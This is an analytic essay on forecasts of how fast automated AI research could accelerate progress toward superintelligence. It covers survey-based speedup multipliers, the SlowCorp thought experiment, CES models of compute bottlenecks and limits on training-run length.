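The lowest guesses multiply to 1.9 and the highest to 18. The published interval is much narrower because the calculation treats the five guesses as independent, so a guess that is too high is usually offset by another that is too low. That assumption is generous, since the same two people made all five guesses and could easily have been too optimistic about all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

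They then round down to 5. A superhuman coder might also help choose experiments or build better training environments, which would raise the figure, but there may be bottlenecks they haven't thought of. Lifland's newer model allows a larger effect in the extreme case. He told AXRP that unlimited coding labour, with today's research taste and a fixed amount of compute for experiments, would make research roughly 15 times faster.

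### Three estimates for a fully automated staff

A SAR chooses the experiments as well as coding them. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated its effect by multiplying the 5 for coding by seven more guesses, including 2 to 8 for the better decisions that come from having many more researchers think about each one. The result was 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They thought this was too high and set it aside.

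Multiplying estimates of separate speed-ups can overstate the total, because the gains overlap. In an interview for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher guessed that experiments without bugs would speed up progress 2 to 5 times, better experiment design 2 to 4 times, smaller experiments 10 times and better use of resources 10 to 100 times. Those guesses multiply to between 400 and 20,000 times, but when asked directly about the overall pace of progress, the same researcher said 20 times. For example, a company that already stops bad experiments early has less to gain from removing their bugs.

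Kokotajlo and Lifland found that the five interviewees' separate factors multiplied to an average of 14, while their direct answers averaged 5. One researcher's factors multiplied to less than their direct answer, so the error can go in either direction. The gap between the averages is also a reason to doubt the 5.8 for the superhuman coder, which comes from the same kind of multiplication. That estimate uses fewer and smaller factors, so it should be less inflated, but rounding it to 5 is a very small correction.

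The second estimate builds up to a SAR in steps. If everyone at the company worked 30 times faster on the same chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland used two polls to find out how much this would hurt.

On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with 10 times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the upper end. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18 times. With a tenth of their compute, their median estimate was 0.6 times their current pace. The calculation needs an estimate for reduced compute, but only these six gave one, and their work seemed to require less compute than most. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for researchers at leading companies.

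To get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they assumed a power law, in which every tenfold cut reduces the pace by the same proportion:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

Research would keep 26% of its pace per hour of working time, so people who work 30 times faster would make progress 7.8 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the formula's result as 0.22 instead, which leads to a speedup of 6.6, which they round to 7. This error affects the result much less than the choice of 0.4 does. The table applies the same formula to other answers from the Slack poll.

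| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Pace with a thirtieth | Value of working 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (lowest answer) | 0.09 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 (Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess) | 0.26 | 7.8 times |
| 0.6 (median answer) | 0.47 | 14 times |
| 1 (highest answer, for theoretical work) | 1 | 30 times |

The power law may also overestimate the pace of research when compute is scarce. The six researchers expected to lose 40% of their pace with a tenth of the compute but to gain only 18% with ten times as much. If compute matters more the less of it people have, they would work more slowly with a thirtieth of it than the formula predicts.

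However, Kokotajlo and Lifland made the estimate before remembering that AI workers don't sleep. If nights and weekends are counted, the AIs would arguably be 60 or 100 times faster. Lifland would therefore raise the estimate from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7 because longer hours help less than faster thinking and the poll had asked only about a tenfold cut.

The next step multiplies the number of workers by 30, which the forecasters count as a factor of 3. The step after that makes everyone as good as the company's best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, while the forecasters had guessed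 4. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they assumed making everyone as good as the best would give it half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, or √6.25 = 2.5.

Multiplying 7 by 3 and by 2.5 gives 52.5. The discount for workers who think alike roughly halves this, and the final estimate is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Replacing 22% with 26% would raise the estimate to about 29.

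The third estimate uses Forethought's interviews more directly. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had "30 AI-powered copies of each person", each working 30 times as fast. Compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and running the copies would not reduce the compute available for experiments. The interviewers then asked how long various amounts of progress would take.

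| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace | Time needed with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

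Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average on a logarithmic scale at about 5. They doubled it to get the speedup for software alone, because roughly half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies wouldn't speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5, because the workers would all match the best researcher, and got about 25. Their simulation gives 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112. Since this was close to the 26 from the second method, they settled on 25.

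### What can such small surveys support?

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since both use the 2.5 from the same eight friends. Only the second method discounts for workers who think alike, and applying the same discount to the third would cut its multiplier from 24 to about 12. The third also depends heavily on one researcher, who answered 20. Without that answer, the average falls from 5 to 3.5 and the multiplier from 24 to about 17.

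None of the samples was random. Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Asking more people would help with this, but they would still be guessing, because no one has worked at a company with 900 times its usual supply of labour. People can be badly wrong even about their present work. The developers in METR's trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

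The wording of a question can mislead people too. METR (2026) distinguishes between how much faster people work with AI and how much more valuable their work becomes. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project. METR's impression is that people often answer with the speed gain even when asked about value, and that this usually overstates the gain. Someone imagining 30 fast copies of themselves could easily make the same mistake.

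In a more structured forecasting study by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave an 8% chance. These low probabilities don't contradict a multiplier of 25, because the participants had to consider whether AI would automate research by then at all, while Kokotajlo and Lifland start by assuming that it has.

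None of the five interviewees thought that 900 times as much labour would make progress anything like 900 times faster, and none thought that it would make no difference, so both views look unlikely. But we can't use the surveys to determine whether progress would be 10 or 50 times faster, and that difference would matter a great deal to a company or government trying to keep up.

### A company with slow employees

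Another approach is to imagine taking labour away. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute. The estimates are by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In the table, an H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
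| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading company | A mixture, including some of the best | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company staffed by AIs that work 50 times faster, so one calendar year feels like 50 years to them. SlowCorp works 50 times slower than NormalCorp.

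Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he thinks AutomatedCorp should also progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve almost nothing but AutomatedCorp to do little better than NormalCorp has to explain why extra labour would stop mattering at about the level companies have now. Greenblatt adds that if aliens worked 50 times slower than humans, NormalCorp would look to them the way AutomatedCorp looks to us.

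One possible explanation is that extra workers help less as a company grows, so Greenblatt made SlowCorp's staff only a fifth the size of NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times the size. A week may also be too short to start anything worthwhile. And companies presumably balance their spending on people and chips, in which case losing labour could hurt more than gaining it helps. He compares this to a wheat farm, which would produce far less with a hundredth of its water but not much more with a hundred times as much. He doubts this matters much for AI, because the compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and researchers have kept finding good uses for it.

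A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which hasn't grown ten-million-fold. Greenblatt replied that a company could build a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which he didn't think was so bad.

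Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher, but uses methods designed for people who have far fewer. If companies had always had this much compute per researcher, they would have automated their searches for good settings and developed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than it first appears. Part of its disadvantage comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp gains nothing by avoiding that part. This is a strong objection to the tenfold guess, though the commenter said they had no idea how quickly such a world would make progress.

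A third commenter preferred to think of AutomatedCorp as a company with more researchers, who also have longer to think between experiments. They suspected that the extra thinking would soon add little. They also expected a larger team to have trouble pooling its research taste, because people acquire taste mostly by running experiments. Someone else broadly accepted the argument but expected a speed-up closer to 10 times than 20, since a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel (a λ of 0.4), having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to making each worker about 5 times faster, on top of the 50-fold speed advantage they would already have.

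His 20 is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25, but it adds little independent support, because it is one person's guess about a company that doesn't exist and Lifland helped to write both pieces. The thought experiment is more useful for finding out where people disagree, since someone who rejects a large speed-up has to say which of the differences between the companies is their reason.

### Beyond the best human researcher

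The multipliers for SIAR and superintelligence come from the same survey of eight friends. Their median estimate, for research taste alone, was that a company whose researchers all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times faster than one whose researchers all had median taste. A SIAR is two such gaps above the best researcher, so Kokotajlo and Lifland square 3.25 to get about 10, then multiply 25 by 10 to get 250.

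The forecasters estimated that the distance from SIAR to superintelligence is about 1.25 times the distance from SAR to SIAR, which would multiply the pace of research by 10^1.25, or about 18. They reduced this to 8 because they expect the returns to research to decline, which gives superintelligence a multiplier of 250 × 8, or 2,000. The SIAR multiplier of 250 is sensitive to the survey's estimate of the taste gap because the gap is squared. It would be 100 if the gap were 2, and 625 if the gap were 5.

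Kokotajlo and Lifland think research taste could go well beyond that of the best humans, since it seems to vary enormously between people with no sign of a ceiling. They guess that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them would have about ten times better taste than anyone alive today, and could make the same progress with a tenth of the resources. AI minds could differ from ours far more than people do from each other. They compare guessing at the upper limit to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

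One of Forethought's interviewees disagreed, saying that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments and that random noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. If so, an AI far more intelligent than any human might still not learn ten times as much from each experiment.

The multiplier also becomes harder to interpret. It would be infinite for a discovery that people could never make. In AI 2027 it reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading that number as a kind of average over fields where AI is only a thousand times faster and fields where humans would never reach the same results.

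### From human-only years to calendar time

Dividing the human-only years for a step by the multiplier at its start overstates the time needed, because the AI improves along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from one milestone to the next. If *H* is the number of human-only years and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂ by the same proportion for each equal share of the work, then:

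calendar time = *H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

The table compares three calculations with the published medians, all in years.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Divided by the starting multiplier | Divided by the final multiplier | With a rising multiplier | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
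| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula matches the last two medians. The first median is lower because the simulation includes the 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a SAR, in which case the step takes no time.

Dividing by the starting multipliers gives a takeoff of almost two years, so letting the multiplier rise cuts the time by more than half. The three published medians add up to about nine months, but the median dates in the forecast are thirteen months apart, from March 2027 to April 2028. The totals differ because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, and the median of the sum of such skewed distributions is usually longer than the sum of their medians. The 80% interval runs from 0.04 to 56 years for the second step and from 0.01 to more than 100 years for the third.

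These intervals leave out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation holds fixed, a limitation Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the SAR's multiplier were 8, the bottom of the range from their second method, and the two later multipliers shrank in proportion, the whole takeoff would last about two years instead of ten months. At the top of that range, 139, it would last about four months.

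The number of human-only years could change the answer much more. If the last step needed a million human-only years, the upper end of the published range, it would still take 500 years at a constant multiplier of 2,000.

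## Would a fixed supply of computing power hold research back?

A fixed stock of chips would slow AI researchers down, but forecasters disagree about whether it would also cap the speed of research, no matter how many AI researchers there were. The only estimate based on AI companies' own spending gives two opposite answers, and which one is right depends mostly on whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do.

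### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It used press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. According to these reports, OpenAI would spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on running finished models. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, for a total of $2 billion. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion.

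It then estimated what the final runs cost. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the lowest values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the highest gives about $1.2 billion. So the 10% is rough, but even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

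MiniMax's 22.6% is rough too, because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, though Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because the cost of Hailuo's experiments is still in the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

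These figures are shares of spending. Chips are idle more of the time during experiments, while people wait for results or fix failed jobs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the calculations. It is also unclear how much of the 90% is spent testing new ideas.

A company that already spends most of its compute budget on exploratory research can't get much more compute for it by reassigning chips. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute bill on research other than final training runs. Cancelling every final run and no longer serving customers would have given that research only about 50% more compute. To go much faster, its researchers would have needed more chips or ways to learn more from each experiment.

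### The formula behind the argument

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, E is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker.

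When ρ is above zero, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below zero, they are complements. As L grows without limit, L^ρ then shrinks towards zero, and with E still at 1 the formula leaves a maximum pace of

α^(1/ρ)

The table shows how many times faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, if α is 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
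|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 43 | about 87 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses this formula to restate an objection from researchers at Epoch AI. The researchers cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times faster than today. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, because nothing could speed up the research further. Davidson had heard that estimates for other parts of the economy put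 ρ between −1.2 and −0.15.

He sets α at 0.5 throughout and considers it less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to α. With ρ at −0.2, raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, and lowering α to one third raises it to 243. If a company divides its budget sensibly, α should be close to compute's current share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. This is only a rough guide because that cost includes more than experiments, but it suggests that α could easily be above one half.

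Even if there is no ceiling, a high α reduces the speedup from extra labour. With ρ at zero and α at two thirds, a thousand times as much labour would make research only ten times faster.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They compared the change in relative prices with the change in compute per employee to estimate how readily the companies had substituted compute for researchers.

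They estimated σ with two models. In the baseline model, the inputs are labour and the amount of research compute, and the estimated σ of 2.58 makes the two strong substitutes. In the second, compute matters only through the number of "near-frontier" experiments it allows, meaning experiments whose size grows in proportion to the company's training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

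The two models disagree because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, wages stay the same, and a company's largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment 1% the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that compute rises from 50% to 80% of the company's research budget. If we measure the input in units of compute, the company is spending a larger share of its budget on something that got cheaper, as it would if compute could replace labour. If we count frontier experiments instead, the company is spending a larger share on something that got more expensive, presumably because it couldn't do without it.

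Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and assumptions.

| Version | σ, with compute as the input | σ, with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have started helping | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which had the best pay data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
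| Using local wages to adjust for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is true of the second column of estimates but not quite of the first. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1, but its standard error is about 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Even someone who prefers the baseline model therefore can't be confident that there is no ceiling.

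The other model has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ if it stays constant, but it may well have changed. Worse, the assumption means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The model's close fit, explaining 98% of the variation, isn't reassuring, because training compute is one of the explanatory variables and the researchers also used it to calculate the quantity they were explaining.

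Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also have reason to doubt the baseline, because adding training compute to the calculation changed σ enormously, when it should not have changed σ at all if the baseline were correct.

Both of them later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". Better data would help, but the paper adds that no one knows whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* interprets the limited data as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but also says it is unclear whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour,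 notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress but leaves this to future research.

### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ is probably higher in AI research than in most of the economy, which would make compute less of a constraint. One of his reasons is that economists estimate ρ from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas in a takeoff the ratio of labour to compute would change by a factor of thousands or millions. Economists also chose the CES formula mainly because its mathematics is convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason not to trust a ceiling of six. But the true curve could also flatten sooner than the formula predicts, so the argument makes the ceiling more uncertain without showing that compute matters less.

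The history of AI is better evidence against a very low ρ. The formula limits what extra compute can do without more labour, just as it limits what extra labour can do without more compute. If ρ were −0.4, the ten-million-fold growth in research compute that Greenblatt cited would have made research less than six times faster with no added researchers. Companies did hire many more researchers, but nowhere near ten million times as many, so most of the extra compute should have been nearly worthless, yet they kept buying it. The commenter's objection to Greenblatt applies here too, because the number of near-frontier experiments has grown much less than total research compute.

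Davidson also points out that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because people need time to reorganise. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but eventually someone finds a way of working that needs fewer machines per person. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That is plausible if they can do it just by thinking, but if they need experiments to learn which new methods work, compute limits how fast they can reorganise. Trammell's argument about tools for dividing up research raises a similar doubt, because someone has to develop those tools.

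In principle, AI workers could even replace experiments by working through a neural network's calculations themselves. Davidson uses this only to show that a strict ceiling can't hold for unlimited labour. In practice, the workers would run on chips and use far more compute than the experiments they replaced.

### Better researchers and smaller experiments

Economic data mostly cover cases where a company hired more workers, so they provide little evidence about what happens when workers become much smarter or think much faster, as AI researchers would. Davidson expects those gains to depend less on compute, and cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, who thought better colleagues would speed up research a great deal.

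The formula doesn't support this argument. If being smarter counts only as having more labour, it raises L and leaves the ceiling unchanged. Better researchers can raise the ceiling only by learning more from the same compute, which in effect increases E. That seems likely to some extent, since a good researcher runs fewer pointless experiments and notices more in the results, but how far this can go is an open question.

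Better algorithms could also increase E. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it also halves the compute needed for any experiment on a model of that ability. The same chips can then run twice as many of these experiments, as well as more AI workers. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research whatever the value of ρ, so the pace would have no fixed ceiling. Davidson says this completely undermines the original objection, which assumed that one input stayed fixed.

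But this only works if experiments on earlier models are still useful. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training run, a better algorithm makes each experimental model more capable but doesn't allow more experiments, because the same chips can still run only the same number at that size. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their second model. They show that if labour and near-frontier experiments are complements, progress on a fixed stock of chips can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that condition fairly implausible, partly because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed human staff.

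Davidson has two replies. The first is that researchers may be able to predict how an idea will work in a large model from ever smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's equations include a factor *x* for this. If tests a thousandth the size of a frontier run are just as informative, *x* is 1,000, and the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as constant, but if researchers became much better at extrapolating from small tests, *x* would rise and the same chips could run more useful experiments. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed were unsure how often many small experiments could replace a large one, because some algorithms work only in large models.

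Davidson's other reply is that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck, and it hasn't. This is probably his best evidence, but it may overstate what researchers could achieve through small experiments alone, because some of that progress may have come from using known ideas in larger training runs, as with the Transformer.

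### Research that needs little compute

AI companies can also improve their products without running experiments that use a lot of computing power, for example by writing better scaffolding or having models generate their own training data. The CES formula describes a process that stalls if either labour or computing power runs short. Davidson thinks AI research may be more like a search with several routes to superintelligence, where only one has to work. AI researchers would then concentrate on whichever route made the best use of abundant labour.

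Cunningham and colleagues explain why progress on such a route might not last. Suppose a company needs two processes to build a model, each using half of the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, the total falls only by half. Some work also has a natural limit. If a piece of chip code already uses 50% of what the hardware can do, no amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast. They therefore think automation could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

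Davidson's argument holds only if the routes that need little compute lead to superintelligence, or at least to a way of running the compute-heavy experiments with less compute. Nobody has shown that any of these routes leads to either.

### How likely is an explosion on fixed chips?

Davidson bases his preferred range of ρ on how high he thinks the ceiling is. He thinks it is implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would make progress less than 10 times faster than today, which rules out values of ρ below −0.3. He also finds a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible, which leaves a most likely range between −0.2 and 0. These judgements come from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, so they have the same weaknesses as the surveys about working with a tenth of the compute. He notes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

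Davidson says that within that range, compute would hardly matter early in a takeoff but could matter a lot after labour had grown by several factors of ten. The table partly supports this. With ten times the labour, research goes only slightly faster at a ρ of zero than at −0.2, but with a thousand times the labour it already goes three times faster.

He tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

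How fast research would have to go depends on how fast software is already improving. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold improvement takes five years at today's pace, so research would have to go more than five times faster on average. If software improves only threefold a year, the same gain takes about ten and a half years, and research would have to go more than ten times faster. Under the ceiling from the manufacturing estimate, the second case would be impossible, and the first would be barely possible if ideas didn't get any harder to find. With a ceiling of 32, compute wouldn't rule out either case, and the result would depend on how quickly ideas got harder to find.

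### Testing it directly

Experiments could answer this better than more analysis of company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying each team's labour and compute. A company could also have researchers develop new algorithms using only small training runs, then test those algorithms in a very large one. Only a few companies have enough chips for that large run.

No AI company has published a randomised experiment of this kind. In related small-scale work, Epoch AI sorted known algorithms by whether they appear only in the largest models or also in small ones, and then tested that distinction.

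There is more evidence about today's AI agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a test in which an agent repeated eight research projects, three times each, on eight H100s instead of less powerful A6000 chips. The average score its papers received from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limiting factor. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents usually stopped improving their results after about nine hours and spent most of the remaining budget on retries, debugging and experiments much like earlier ones.

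Despite these results, compute could still be important in a takeoff. Extra compute is of little use to a researcher who can't think of good experiments, but a superhuman AI researcher would presumably have plenty of good ideas and might well run short of chips to test them. Repeating the same tests as agents improve should show whether extra compute starts to help them more.

The tests do suggest that researchers could get more from the compute they have. *ComputeWise* (2026) compares the time an agent takes to reach a correct answer, using the chips reserved for it, with the time a careful schedule would take for the same task. To make this affordable, it replays the results of real training runs at their original speed. Eight models from leading AI companies spent 52% of their chip time on work that the answer required. Eliminating all the waste would therefore nearly double the useful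 work, which is close to the top of the 1.2 to 2 times range that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for wasting less compute.

*RSIGym* (2026) comes closer to the experiment that forecasters need. Its agents try to improve AI models with a fixed budget, which they can divide as they like between generating data, training and evaluation. Researchers can vary only the budget and see how much the results change. By also varying the number or quality of the agents, they could in principle estimate how well labour can replace compute, at least for small models.

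### Chips in the real world

Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips during a takeoff. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so tripling the chips available for experiments would raise a ceiling of 32 times today's pace to 96 times.

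But more chips may not mean more near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the number of largest-scale training runs the world's chips could support would fall by about a fifth to a third each year.

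A company can avoid this by not making its largest training run any bigger. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. During a takeoff, a company could put all its new chips into experiments and wait to train a larger model until its AI researchers had found better methods. It would give up some capability in the meantime, which might be hard to accept if its competitors were releasing larger models.

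Steady growth in the number of chips would make progress faster, but that alone wouldn't keep it accelerating. For that, either software would have to improve at an increasing rate or chip production would have to speed up. For a few years, leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. After that, Epoch AI points out, the world would have to build computing capacity faster than it does now. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy.

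## How far can the time an experiment takes be shortened?

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they can shorten a single experiment only so far, because a training run is a series of steps that have to happen in order. Trammell calls this serial depth. He argues that extra compute only adds more streams of experiments, and that shortening each stream takes better technology, such as faster chips. This is a little too strong, since extra chips do shorten a run up to a point.

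### What sets the length of a training run

At each step, the model processes a batch of text, the chips work out how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors, and the training program adjusts the parameters. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin early. This gives

training time = number of steps × time per step

Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million. That takes a million steps, and at eight seconds a step the run lasts about 93 days.

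With twice as many chips, the company could double the size of each batch and take half as many steps, but only up to a point. A batch is a sample of text used to estimate which way to adjust the parameters. Once the sample is large enough to give a reliable estimate, a larger one adds little. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calls this point the critical batch size.

The company could instead split each step among more chips. But the data must pass through the model's layers one after another, and the corrections then pass back in reverse. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can start, and with enough chips the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will limit training runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that at about 2 × 10³¹ they would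 hit a "latency wall", where the minimum time per step rules out a larger run. Much larger batches might push both limits back.

Forethought put final training runs at about three months in 2025. Most experiments are far smaller than these and finish within minutes or overnight. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

### The research cycle with faster workers

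A training run is only part of an experiment. In early 2024, Lifland wrote a simple model of the whole process, which he described in *Pseudocode for the model*. Ten research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, and each experiment takes

cycle time = design + coding + running + analysis

In the model, better AI speeds up design, coding and analysis but not the computation itself, although better monitoring can reduce the time wasted on a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they haven't had time to explore this approach in detail, but the formula is useful without the rest of the model.

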